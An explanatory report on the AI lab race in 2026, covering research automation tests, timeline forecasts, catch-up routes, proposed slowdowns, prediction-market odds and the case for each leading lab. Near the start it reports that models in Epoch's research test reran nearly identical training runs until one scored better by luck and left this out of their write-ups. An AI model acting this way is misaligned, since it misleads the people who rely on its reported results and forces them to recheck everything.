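Epoch AI tested whether models could do research from start to finish (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time and asked them to invent a better method for the later stage of training. Epoch compared their methods with a human technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after an adjustment for slower training, or 35% on a generous reading. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

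Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by luck, and neither write-up properly disclosed this. People would have to check every result, which would cancel some of the time saved. But the test covers only one technique, and the labs have stronger models than the two that Epoch used. The result suggests that AI could not yet invent independently in the summer of 2026. It does not contradict the evidence that AI makes human researchers faster.

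*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) tested that effect more directly. People randomly assigned to use either Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 spent eight hours making a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic released the two models four months apart. On this kind of work, a lab whose tools are four months old is at a real disadvantage, though the trial was a small pilot and AI does this task especially well.

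### When research might become fully automatic

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when AI will take over research. Its August 2026 update looks for the date of an "automated coder", meaning an AI so good that the leading company would sooner dismiss its software engineers than give up using AI for code. The simplest method takes the present speed-up in coding, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. The group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated a twofold speed-up, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20:

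5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That gives a date of about May 2028, but the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the inputs. AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic's staff surveys would imply a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would move the date up to autumn 2027.

In November the group moved its forecasts much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpreted METR's findings as showing that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of that by November below 4%. Unless companies deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

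These forecasts give METR's report little independent support, because Lifland and colleagues call it their biggest single source. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more sceptical. He checks forecasts of the length of task that AI can complete against data from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* had projected.

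In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and run in millions of copies. That autumn, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave this a chance of about 6%. Redwood took the forecast to imply that AI could fully automate AI research, and proposed counting it as wrong if AI clearly could not do so by July 2027.

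The main argument was that the forecast required progress far faster than the trend. METR's data suggested that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 16-hour software tasks about half the time, which is far short of replacing research engineers. Redwood Research also calculated that, for the forecast to hold, Anthropic's research engineers would have to be 1.8 times as fast in March 2026 and about five times as fast in September.

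Progress has since been faster than the trend predicted. METR measured Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in the spring, at least half a year early. Anthropic's staff reported larger gains than Redwood Research's schedule required, although self-reports tend to overstate gains. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research now says he was seriously wrong about the pace, and the 6% estimate looks too low in hindsight. Anthropic could still miss its date. According to Rodriguez, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from end to end by August, and only under supervision.

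### How followers catch up

**Published methods.** In 2017 researchers at Google published the Transformer, the design all current frontier models use, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Publication now helps AI systems as well as people. GPT-6 Astra got the best score on Epoch's research test by partly rebuilding the human technique, which it had probably learned from the published paper. It didn't match the original, so a paper does not convey everything the researchers know.

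Companies have responded by publishing less. Anthropic redacted METR's report partly to keep useful details from rivals. If Anthropic is right that these details would help rivals, secrecy will make leads last longer than they did when labs published freely.

A lead can shrink when staff leave, because they take knowledge that the company keeps secret. Former OpenAI employees, including Tom Brown, first author on the GPT-3 paper, founded Anthropic in 2021. Three years later Anthropic had the top model on Epoch's index. This is the clearest case of departing staff erasing a lead, though it also took a great deal of investment. Meta's expensive hiring is a less clear case.

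A follower can use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. This takes far fewer resources than discovering how to get good answers from scratch. The best available estimate, a rough one from the Institute for Progress, is that distillation closes half of the gap China would otherwise have.

Distillation works only on models that the follower can query. A leader can prevent it by keeping its best model to itself, but then it gives up the revenue from selling that model. Leaders may accept the lost revenue if the model is worth more as a researcher than as a product, which would make distillation matter less just as research becomes automated.

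Stolen weights would close the gap in capability at once. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. In August, the AI Futures Project doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI was secure even against criminal groups and insiders, if insiders include AI agents. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #190* that OpenAI caught an employee planting a listening device. This is evidence of weak security and attempts to exploit it, but it doesn't prove that anyone has stolen a frontier model.

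A country that stole the leader's AI would also need chips to keep up. In Cotra's formula, if it had a sixteenth of the leader's compute, it would make discoveries at a quarter of the leader's speed or less, so it would fall behind again.

Anthropic has promised stronger protection once its AI doubles the pace of progress. In August it said that it had not reached this point, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models already had. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since told investors that it has reached this point, but not what it will do in response.

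Anyone can build on an open-weight model, so a newcomer need never be much further behind the frontier than the best of these models, which trailed it by about four months in early 2026. Large companies use them too. According to Mowshowitz, Microsoft built Microsoft-Decision-1 on a small version of Alibaba's Qwen. Open-weight models help companies that are far behind much more than they help Google or OpenAI, which already have better models.

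### What a slowdown would do to the order

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he urged the leading labs to slow down voluntarily so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express. The labs have not yet agreed on terms, which would determine who gains from a slowdown.

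A slowdown can preserve or erase a four-month lead, leaving aside any speed-up from AI. If every lab works at half speed, the order and the gap in capability stay the same, but the follower needs eight months to cover that gap instead of four. If the labs agree on a maximum capability and the leader has already reached it, the follower catches up in four months. If only the leader halves its pace, it loses its lead after eight months. Anthropic similarly wrote that one lab pausing by itself would change who was in front but achieve little else.

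The choice of measure also affects which labs a limit would favour. OpenAI has proposed pacing by how well models predict text after pretraining, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*. That limit would not restrict reinforcement learning, so a lab that is good at this later stage could keep improving its models. A limit on training operations would favour labs that get more out of each operation, and Anthropic has presented itself as one of them.

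Each lab would also need to know that the others had slowed. Anthropic says that it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But it warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who continued in secret could take the lead. The United States and the Soviet Union learned to verify limits on missiles, but it took decades to build the means and the trust. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access, which would help verify what American companies are doing but not Chinese ones.

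The main objection to an American slowdown is that it would help China. If American labs halved their pace and Chinese labs kept theirs, a seven-month lead would disappear in 14 months. Catching up would probably take longer than that, because Chinese labs would have fewer new American models to learn from and would still be short of chips. But a long slowdown by the United States alone could still end its lead, which is why advocates want other countries to slow down too.

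Lifland and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that if American companies race to build an automated researcher they can't protect, China may steal it anyway. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. The strength of their argument depends on how likely theft is, and nobody outside the companies and the intelligence agencies has good evidence on that.

### Could a national lead become permanent?

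A country's lead normally fades as others adopt the same technology. Britain industrialised first, and in 1880 it made about 23% of the world's manufactured goods, according to the economic historian Paul Bairoch. By 1900 the United States had overtaken it. Some writers on AI think the next leader could instead outgrow the rest of the world combined, without conquering anyone.

The argument from the example of the two labs also applies to economic output. Suppose the United States produces a quarter of world output, and AI raises its growth to 30% a year while everyone else grows at 3%. The United States would pass half of world output in a little under five years and 90% in about 14. These growth rates are invented, and the 14-year estimate assumes that no other country learns to grow as fast in that time.

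A lag like today's would have a much smaller effect. If the rest of the world reached 30% growth seven months after the United States, the American share would rise from 25% to about 28% and then stay there. Seven months would be decisive only if growth were far faster. If American output doubled every three and a half months, the same lag would raise its share to about 57%. So a decisive and permanent national advantage requires either a lag of many years or growth far faster than any country has achieved.

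The main reason to doubt that an early lead would grow is that factories, power stations and mines take time to build, even with better designs. Anthropic, which expects very rapid progress in AI, says that self-improving AI would not immediately change industrial production. Robots that build more robots could weaken this limit, and Anthropic expects robotics to follow soon after self-improving AI. The leader would also need goods from other countries, such as Dutch lithography machines and Chinese gallium, and the suppliers could ask for access to AI in return.

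A country might instead try to make its lead permanent by force. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises a scenario in which the American government forms closer ties with the AI companies after it sees that AI could be decisive in cyberwarfare. A state that could disable its rivals' data centres could keep its lead without growing faster than they do. But in the same scenario, China steals the leading American model and stays nearly level, and an arms race follows.

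## What prediction markets and forecasters have said

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. The two largest markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, both offer contracts on which AI model will be best on a given date. According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026), trading in Polymarket's monthly contracts totaled about $200 million between August 2025 and October 2026. The prices on these markets are dated forecasts that anyone can check, which is rare for predictions about AI, but the contracts are much narrower than their titles suggest.

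### What a contract pays for

A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents implies a chance of roughly 70%. A trader who thinks the chance is 80% can expect to make 10 cents on each contract bought at that price. Such traders buy, which pushes the price up towards their estimate.

Polymarket's *Which company has the best AI model end of March?* defines "best" as first on Arena's text leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes. Polymarket checks the leaderboard at noon Eastern time on March 31 and pays out on the company that owns the top model. It uses the ranking without "style control", Arena's adjustment for the length and formatting of answers, so a model can rank higher because voters like long, neatly formatted replies. If two companies tie, the one whose name comes first alphabetically wins.

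Kalshi's monthly contracts name a model instead of a company, so a trader can be right about the company and still lose. Under Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* terms, the named model must be first at 10 a.m. Eastern time, two hours before Polymarket checks. In July, September and October 2026, none of the models Kalshi had listed came first, so all of its contracts paid nothing, while Polymarket paid out on Anthropic twice and on Google once.

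Kalshi also has a year-end contract by company, which uses the same leaderboard. Kalshi has written terms for another type of contract, which pays if an organisation has the top model on any day before a deadline. Prices for the two types can differ widely. In May 2026, traders in Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* gave Google a 77% chance of being first at some point before the end of the year. A month later, traders gave it a 15% chance of being first on 31 December itself.

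None of these contracts measures progress towards more advanced AI. OpenAI led Epoch AI's index at nine of the 13 month-ends from August 2025 to August 2026, but it didn't win any month on Polymarket. The two rankings had the same leader at only four of those month-ends. Kalshi's winning model for June 2026 was a version of February's Claude Opus 4.6, although Anthropic had released the much more capable Fable 5 three weeks earlier.

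Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), by the head of the forecasting company FutureSearch, argues that these markets are too poor to help anyone choose a supplier or a policy, partly because AI experts don't regard Arena as a credible measure. This slightly understates their value to a company that sells a chatbot, but it is fair for anyone trying to predict who will first automate research.

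### How much money is behind the prices

Prices are most informative when many people have money at stake, but the amount traded varies widely between contracts. By 15 June 2026, Polymarket's contract for the end of that month had drawn $15 million, according to CryptoSlate's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* (2026). By 14 June, Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* had drawn $11,618 across all companies, including $726 on Google.

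In May, the contract on reaching first place by the end of the year showed Alibaba at 9% with nothing traded and Z.ai at 11% with $82 traded. The prices of the 12 companies listed besides Google and OpenAI added up to 132%. Taken literally, this means traders expected one or two of them to reach first place within about seven months. More likely, nobody had bothered to correct the prices.

Betting against an unlikely outcome earns very little. A trader who is sure that Alibaba will fail must put up 91 cents to earn nine, and wait months for the money. The same problem keeps near-certain contracts a few cents below $1, as PredictMarketCap's *The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (2026) points out. Small price differences between unlikely companies are therefore almost no evidence of which is more likely to succeed.

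A contract with low trading volume can still have a reliable price. On 29 July, the year-end contract on SpaceXAI, which Polymarket still listed as xAI, had traded only about $1,000 in a day. But traders had $35,100 of orders waiting, and buyers' and sellers' prices were 0.2 cents apart, according to Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*. Anyone who thought the contract's implied probability of 3% was badly wrong could have traded against it. Kalshi limits such corrections somewhat with an "accountability level" of $25,000 per trader on each model, beyond which an exchange can question a position.

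In Asterisk's analysis of about 5,700 settled markets on Polymarket and Kalshi, markets with more trading were more accurate if they ran for at least 90 days, but there was no significant relationship for shorter ones. This suggests that more trading would most improve the accuracy of the thinly traded year-end contracts, though the analysis covers many subjects besides AI.

### The prices since December 2025

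By the time Kubinec's *Prediction markets* reported Polymarket's odds for the coming year, Google had won every month since at least August 2025. Traders gave it a 74% chance of leading at the end of March 2026 and 65% at the end of June. On 12 January its price for March was 79%. Anthropic was at 3.6%, behind xAI and OpenAI.

Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.6 and won the February market. Its price in the March market was 97% by 24 March and 99.5% just before the market settled, according to Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of March?*. Anthropic also won every later month through September, so both December forecasts for Google were wrong.

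Traders revised their forecasts for the end of 2026 in the same direction. Octagon AI recorded the prices in February, and Solflare's *Best AI at the end of 2026?* recorded them in April. The March and April figures come from Kalshi, and the June and July figures come from Polymarket.

| Price on | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | 48% | Not given | 14% | Octagon AI |
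| 24 March | 26% | 48% | 14% | PredictMarketCap |
| April | 26% | 51% | 15% | Solflare |
| 14 June | 15% | 67% | 11% | Polymarket |
| 29 July | 12% | Not given | 9% | Orrery |

Google's price for the end of the year fell by three-quarters in under six months before Google recovered. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reports that on 13 October Google had a 70% chance of winning that month, against 23% for Anthropic and less than 1% for OpenAI. Google did win. Gemini 4 Carbon came out only later in October, so traders either expected the release or thought another Google model was already ahead.

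On 24 November, Google's price for the end of that month was 97%. DeFi Rate had no December price on 1 December, so the latest one in the table is 12%, from July, which is badly out of date. From August 2025 to October 2026, the company that won one month also won the next in 12 of 14 cases. On that record alone, Google would have about an 85% chance of winning on 31 December, although a new model from a competitor could change the ranking within days.

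Prices in 2025 followed a similar pattern. Kalshi opened its market for the end of 2025 in November 2024, when traders agreed that ChatGPT would win. xAI's Grok rose to 35% for two weeks in March 2025, around the release of Grok 3, and then fell back. Kubinec notes that traders favoured Gemini well before Gemini 3 appeared, but its price jumped above 91% only shortly after the release. Traders seem to respond quickly to released models but to be much worse at predicting the next one.

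### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier rule gives a forecast a penalty based on how far its probabilities were from what happened. For a question with several possible answers, the score is

B = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where *pᵢ* is the probability given to answer *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 for the answer that came true and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2.

On 12 January, the prices for the end of March were 79% for Google, 10.3% for xAI, 5.5% for OpenAI, 3.6% for Anthropic, 3% for DeepSeek and 1% for Alibaba. Five other companies were below 1% and hardly affect the result. Since Anthropic won, the score is

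0.79² + 0.103² + 0.055² + (0.036 − 1)² + 0.03² + 0.01² ≈ 1.57

A forecaster who gave all 11 companies the same chance would have scored 0.91. The table shows the same rule applied to other dates for which the list of prices is nearly complete.

| Contract | Prices on | Time left | Winner and its price | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of March 2026 | 12 January | 11 weeks | Anthropic, 3.6% | 1.57 |
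| End of March 2026 | 24 March | 1 week | Anthropic, 96.9% | 0.00 |
| End of June 2026 | 24 March | 14 weeks | Anthropic, 56.7% | 0.34 |
| End of June 2026 | 15 June | 2 weeks | Anthropic, 89.9% | 0.02 |
| End of October 2026 | 13 October | 2½ weeks | Google, 70% | 0.14 |

The March prices for the end of June add up to 116% because each company's contract trades separately. Scaling them down so they total 100% would raise that score from 0.34 to 0.37.

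Only Google's prices are available from December 2025, but they can be scored as yes-or-no forecasts by squaring the difference between the price and the outcome. The 74% for March scores 0.55 and the 65% for June scores 0.42. Both are worse than the 0.25 a coin flip scores under this method.

The year-end contract can't be scored until 31 December. The 14 June prices will score a good 0.14 if Anthropic is first that day, but 1.18 if Google is, which is worse than an equal split of probability would score. The July price implies a 12% chance of a Google win.

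Market prices predicted winners well a week or two before the deadline, but in some cases poorly a few months before. Earlier predictions were harder because leads often ended within six months. The company that won a given month also won three months later in eight of 12 cases, but six months later in only two of nine. In December, traders gave Google a 65% chance of leading six months later, so they seem to have assumed that leads last much longer than they have. However, this comparison uses hindsight, and the winner changed only twice in the whole record.

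These results don't prove that the prices are badly calibrated, since events with a 79% chance fail to happen about one time in five. The stronger evidence against the January prices is that they ranked Anthropic so low when its models were already at or near the top on some measures. Kubinec found other odd prices at the time, including a 36% chance that another company would buy Anthropic by the end of 2026, despite a valuation that made a takeover very hard. Anthropic sold shares to the public instead.

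### Longer-range markets

Some questions on Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet with play money, come closer to what most people mean by leading in AI. Anyone can write a question there, and the person who wrote it usually decides the answer.

The prediction market *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?* concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at most tasks. In April 2025 its 43 traders gave OpenAI a 32% chance of leading, Google 17%, Anthropic 14%, xAI 10% and a Chinese company 3%, with the rest spread over Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and others. The market's author promised to pick the winner based on a subjective impression of the publicly available models.

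The correct answer depends on the judge. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was first on Epoch AI's index and Google was first on Arena. A few weeks later, FutureSearch thought that Anthropic probably had the best model overall. The April prices would score 0.54 if the answer was OpenAI, 0.84 if Google and 0.90 if Anthropic, where lower is better. An equal split over the nine options would score 0.89, so the traders' forecast could count as fairly good or as no better than that split.

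Comments under the question show how much a forecast about companies can depend on recent news. In November 2023, a few days after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, one trader switched their pick from OpenAI to Microsoft, which had offered to hire Altman, and dismissed Google and Meta as having started too late. Altman soon returned to OpenAI, and Google had the top model on Arena less than two years after the comment.

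Two other Manifold markets had Google DeepMind as the favourite to develop AGI first, according to Drew in The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets*, apparently from December 2025. Kalshi and Polymarket traders at the time gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in 2026. Those two contracts depend on an announcement, which OpenAI could make early or not at all, so they can't be compared with a forecast of who will develop AGI first.

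The prediction market *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?* resolves to the first country, or group of countries such as the European Union, whose economy grows at an annualised rate above 30% for at least one quarter, clearly because of AI. In November 2025, the market probabilities were 38% for the United States, 22% for China, 6% for Singapore, and 5% each for Britain and India.

Growth of about 6.8% in one quarter, compounded over four quarters, gives an annualised rate of 30%. One enormous investment could produce that in a small economy, but not in the United States or China, which helps explain why traders gave all other countries a combined 40% chance. A win for a small country under this rule would be weak evidence of who builds the most advanced AI.

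The price is also a weak guide to what informed people believe. Only 24 people had traded, with 808 units of play money, on a question that stays open until 2070. A play-money payout that might come decades later would motivate few people. The 38% is best treated as the rough opinion of a small group of enthusiasts.

### FutureSearch's forecast for 2026

FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, published in January 2026, forecast which lab would lead at the end of the year. Its author, who had spent years forecasting at Google, ranked five labs from 1 (best) to 5 on model quality, data, compute, talent and the automation of research. The ranks and equal-weight averages in this table come from that forecast. The last column counts talent and research automation three times each.

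| Lab | Models | Data | Compute | Talent | Research automation | Average, equal weights | Average, last two ×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

Google comes first when all factors are weighted equally, but the author picked Anthropic, arguing that talent and research automation deserve more weight. The author expects the winner to be the company whose AI does most to speed up its own research. FutureSearch co-wrote the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, which relies on the same idea.

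The author didn't say how much more weight, but the minimum is easy to calculate. Suppose that talent and research automation each count *w* times as much as each of the other factors. Anthropic's ranks then add up to 11 + 2*w* and Google's to 4 + 6*w*. A lower total is better, and the two are equal when

11 + 2w = 4 + 6w, so w = 1.75

Anthropic ranks first if talent and research automation each count more than 1.75 times as much as the other factors, and Google ranks first if they count less. OpenAI's total is 10 + 4*w*, where *w* is the weight on each of those two factors, and it equals Google's when *w* is 3. The author gave Google and OpenAI "perhaps a tied second place", so a weight of about 3 fits the whole ranking.

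The same pick follows without giving any factor extra weight if data is left out. FutureSearch noted that Anthropic led on model quality with the least data of the five companies, and took this as strong evidence that data matters less than people think. Without data, the averages are 2.0 for Anthropic, 2.25 for Google and 2.75 for OpenAI.

The compute column is the least reliable. FutureSearch ranked xAI second, partly because of planned expansion, with OpenAI fourth and Anthropic last, behind Meta. Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 put OpenAI first, followed by Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. If Epoch's order replaces FutureSearch's, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI tie at an average of 2.2, and any extra weight on talent and research automation puts Anthropic ahead.

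Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. FutureSearch called the top three labs effectively tied on models and Google "utterly dominant" in data, but first and second place are one point apart in both columns. Research automation and talent also affect model quality, so the average partly counts the same strength more than once. The result is best read as a summary of the author's judgement, since the arithmetic alone could support any of the three labs.

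The pick of Anthropic has held up well so far in 2026. On 12 January, Polymarket traders gave Anthropic less than a 4% chance of leading at the end of March, and in February they still favoured Google to lead at the end of the year. Anthropic then won eight months in a row on Polymarket and took first place on Epoch's index in June. It also has the best-documented case that AI is speeding up its research, which was the main reason for the pick.

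Google's recovery in the autumn makes the result less clear. In late October, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 on Artificial Analysis's index, one point above Claude Opus 5.5 and two above GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 passed it about two weeks later, according to PYMNTS. Google still leads on Arena. FutureSearch forecast the quality of each company's AI systems "broadly construed", but did not name a measure or give a probability. If different labs still lead on different measures on 31 December, people could reasonably disagree about whether the forecast was right.

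Some of FutureSearch's reasoning has held up less well than its pick. It called xAI's growing chip supply the story to watch and thought xAI might overtake Google in its ability to train large models. Instead, xAI's parent company rented a whole data centre to Anthropic. FutureSearch also predicted that a compute shortage wouldn't slow Anthropic down much. That seems right about the models, though Anthropic still couldn't meet all customer demand.

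### What forecasters said about China

Forecasts about China have been wrong in both directions. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, collected predictions that underestimated it. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, had said on a podcast about two years earlier that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". Eva_B, a forum member, had written that China lacked the resources and the interest to compete with the United States on AGI.

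The post accused the forum of failing to admit these errors. It also argued that advocates of a pause in AI development had relied on the belief that only Western labs mattered. If that belief was false, a pause by Western labs would leave Chinese labs running.

Leahy replied that the post had picked one line from an old podcast, and compared this to blaming someone in 2008 for having said in 2006 that there was no recession. Leahy argued that American companies alone were driving the race in 2023, and that the world had since become worse. Epoch AI's figures support this account of 2023, since no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024. But the recession comparison doesn't quite work, because a statement about risk is partly a forecast rather than only a description of the present.

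Another commenter thought most of the predictions had held up. They assumed that China was short of compute and that its government valued stability and control, and the commenter considered both still true. As expected, China had followed quickly behind American labs and had not overtaken them. This is a good defence of the claim that China would not be first, but not of the claim that it had neither the means nor the wish to compete, because Chinese companies were already releasing models a few months behind the best.

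Garrison, whose writing the post had also quoted, objected that the quotation left out its context. The original passage had criticised a long report for asserting without evidence that China was racing towards AGI, and had explicitly not claimed the opposite. Garrison conceded that DeepSeek's success had probably made the Chinese government more interested in AGI, but did not think that Chinese companies building strong models meant the state was racing to build AGI. For Garrison, evidence of a state race would be something dramatic, such as the government moving much of the country's compute into projects it controlled.

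A critic of one overconfident forecast was overconfident in the opposite direction, answering that China had "obviously caught up" whatever the definition of a race, and saying elsewhere that it was in the lead. Epoch's data contradicts this, showing an average lag of seven months.

Traders had already made a similar mistake. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, the market price for a Chinese model taking first place on Arena rose above 40%, then fell to around 2% by December. On Manifold in April, traders gave a Chinese company only a 3% chance of leading at the end of the year. The questions are different, but someone following the first market in the weeks after R1 would have thought a Chinese lead far more likely than someone following the second.

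One commenter partly excused forecasters for missing DeepSeek because hardly anyone had heard of the company before late 2024. The best available forecast would have been that some unknown Chinese lab would soon do something impressive, which is too vague to score. Forecasters could have avoided this problem by predicting how far behind Chinese models would be, which doesn't require naming a lab. Someone who predicted in 2023 that the best Chinese models would stay more than a year behind could have checked the claim against Epoch's series. The prediction would have been right around May 2024 but wrong on average over the three years.

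## The arguments for Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

Most people who bet on a single company choose Google, Anthropic or OpenAI, for reasons that go beyond the latest rankings. The argument for Google is based on its resources, the one for Anthropic on coding and research automation, and the one for OpenAI on the strength of its unreleased models. Writing each argument as premises and a conclusion makes it easier to see which premise could be false.

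### Google: resources win a long contest

1. Each generation of frontier models needs more chips, electricity and money than the last, and this will go on for years.
2. Google designs its own chips, pays for research out of its profits, holds enormous amounts of data and sells products that billions of people already use. Its DeepMind lab also has one of the best research records in the field.
3. Anthropic and OpenAI have to raise money from investors and rent most of their chips, some of them from Google.
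4. Google can therefore lose the lead many times and still be ahead at the end.

Google's financial advantage matters more the longer the contest lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic and OpenAI each had an independent 10% chance every year of a financial failure that knocked it out. The chance that both survived would be 81% after one year (0.9 × 0.9) and about 12% after ten (0.81 to the tenth power). Google faces almost no such risk. It took in $120 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Haranas (2026), in *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*, and its cloud customers had signed contracts for a further $514 billion.

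Google's year is the best evidence for the argument. In February, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Artificial Analysis's index by four points, but Google then fell behind. It promised a successor, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June and later abandoned it, according to Bloomberg's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*. An analyst told Bloomberg that training such a model can cost up to $400 million, about a third of one per cent of Google's quarterly revenue. By the end of September, Google had drawn level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same index. The lost money hardly mattered to Google, but it had gone more than seven months without a new model above its cheaper Flash line.

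**Chips.** Google has designed TPUs for 12 years. Its cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, says they pay for themselves in half the time ordinary graphics chips take (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud CEO*). This is Google's own claim, and it concerns how quickly rent covers the cost of the hardware, not how good the resulting models are. Prices give outsiders a better check. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found that Argon, the first of the Gemini 4 models, matched Astra at $1.99 per task to Astra's $3.26. But Google had halved its price for the launch, and at the standard price a task costs $3.98, more than Astra.

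Google also sells its chips to its rival Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, expects Anthropic to deploy one gigawatt of them in 2026, five in 2027 and another ten in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's $250B AI Chip Opportunity Takes Aim At NVDA*. For comparison, OpenAI's data centres drew a total of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Google still gets its chips more cheaply than Anthropic does, but it is no longer the only frontier lab with many TPUs.

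**Data.** FutureSearch ranked Google first on data, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May that the company was "a bit behind" in agentic coding, in which a model writes, runs and corrects software over many steps. He blamed the lack of a developer product to generate the kind of usage data that competitors collect and coding agents learn from, according to Search Engine Journal's *Pichai Says Google Needs Gemini 4 To Compete At The Frontier* (2026).

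**Products.** Google's Search, Maps, Gmail and Chrome each have more than a billion users, and versions of Gemini run in nearly everything the company sells, so people will use Google's models even when a competitor's are better. That reach can also slow Google down, because every major Gemini release eventually has to work in Search, YouTube, Maps, Android and dozens of other products (Digital Trends, *Google's next Gemini upgrade might not arrive as soon as expected*).

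DeepMind's research results in 2026 went well beyond chatbots. AlphaProof Code produced a mathematical proof about the code of the messaging app Signal's encryption protocol, according to ynet's *גוגל מורידה את הכפפות*. Gemini Robotics 2.5 learned more than 200 physical tasks, and a humanoid robot running it succeeded 96% of the time on a production line. AlphaGenome 2 locates genetic changes that cause disease.

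Google's results across these areas are impressive, but they will help it lead only if advanced AI needs more than language models. Pichai expects the designs behind language models and world models, which simulate physical surroundings, to converge. If he is right, Google has a head start that a company working mainly on text and code would struggle to match.

Several people behind the record have also left. Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, went to OpenAI in June, and John Jumper, who led work on the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. In August DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, stopped running the lab and became its chair. Gemini's original technical co-leads, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, left to found a start-up, according to Reuters' *Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*.

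### Meta and SpaceXAI as tests

Resources alone have not been enough to lead. Meta has most of what Google has, including a huge advertising business, products with billions of users and a large fleet of chips. SpaceXAI had fewer chips at the end of 2025, but used almost all of them for its own models. Neither company has ever held first place on Epoch AI's index.

They were also well behind in October on the Vals Index, which tests models on professional work and weights each sector by its share of the American economy. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race* gives these scores.

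| Company | Model | Vals Index, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 68.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 63.1% |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 58.2% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 54.9% |

Defenders of the resource argument can reply that Meta's spending may need more time to produce results. Meta rebuilt its lab only in 2025, and in November its newest model, Muse Wonder, ranked above every OpenAI and Anthropic model on Arena. This is harder to argue for SpaceXAI, whose parent company rented a whole data centre to Anthropic. The parent company would probably have kept those chips if it had believed they would put SpaceXAI in the lead.

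Resources do seem necessary, since every company that has led Epoch's index was also among the biggest users of compute. But the argument for Google also depends on Google being about as good as its rivals at turning resources into models, a premise its supporters often leave out. Google's record in coding is the obvious place to check this.

### Google's record in coding agents

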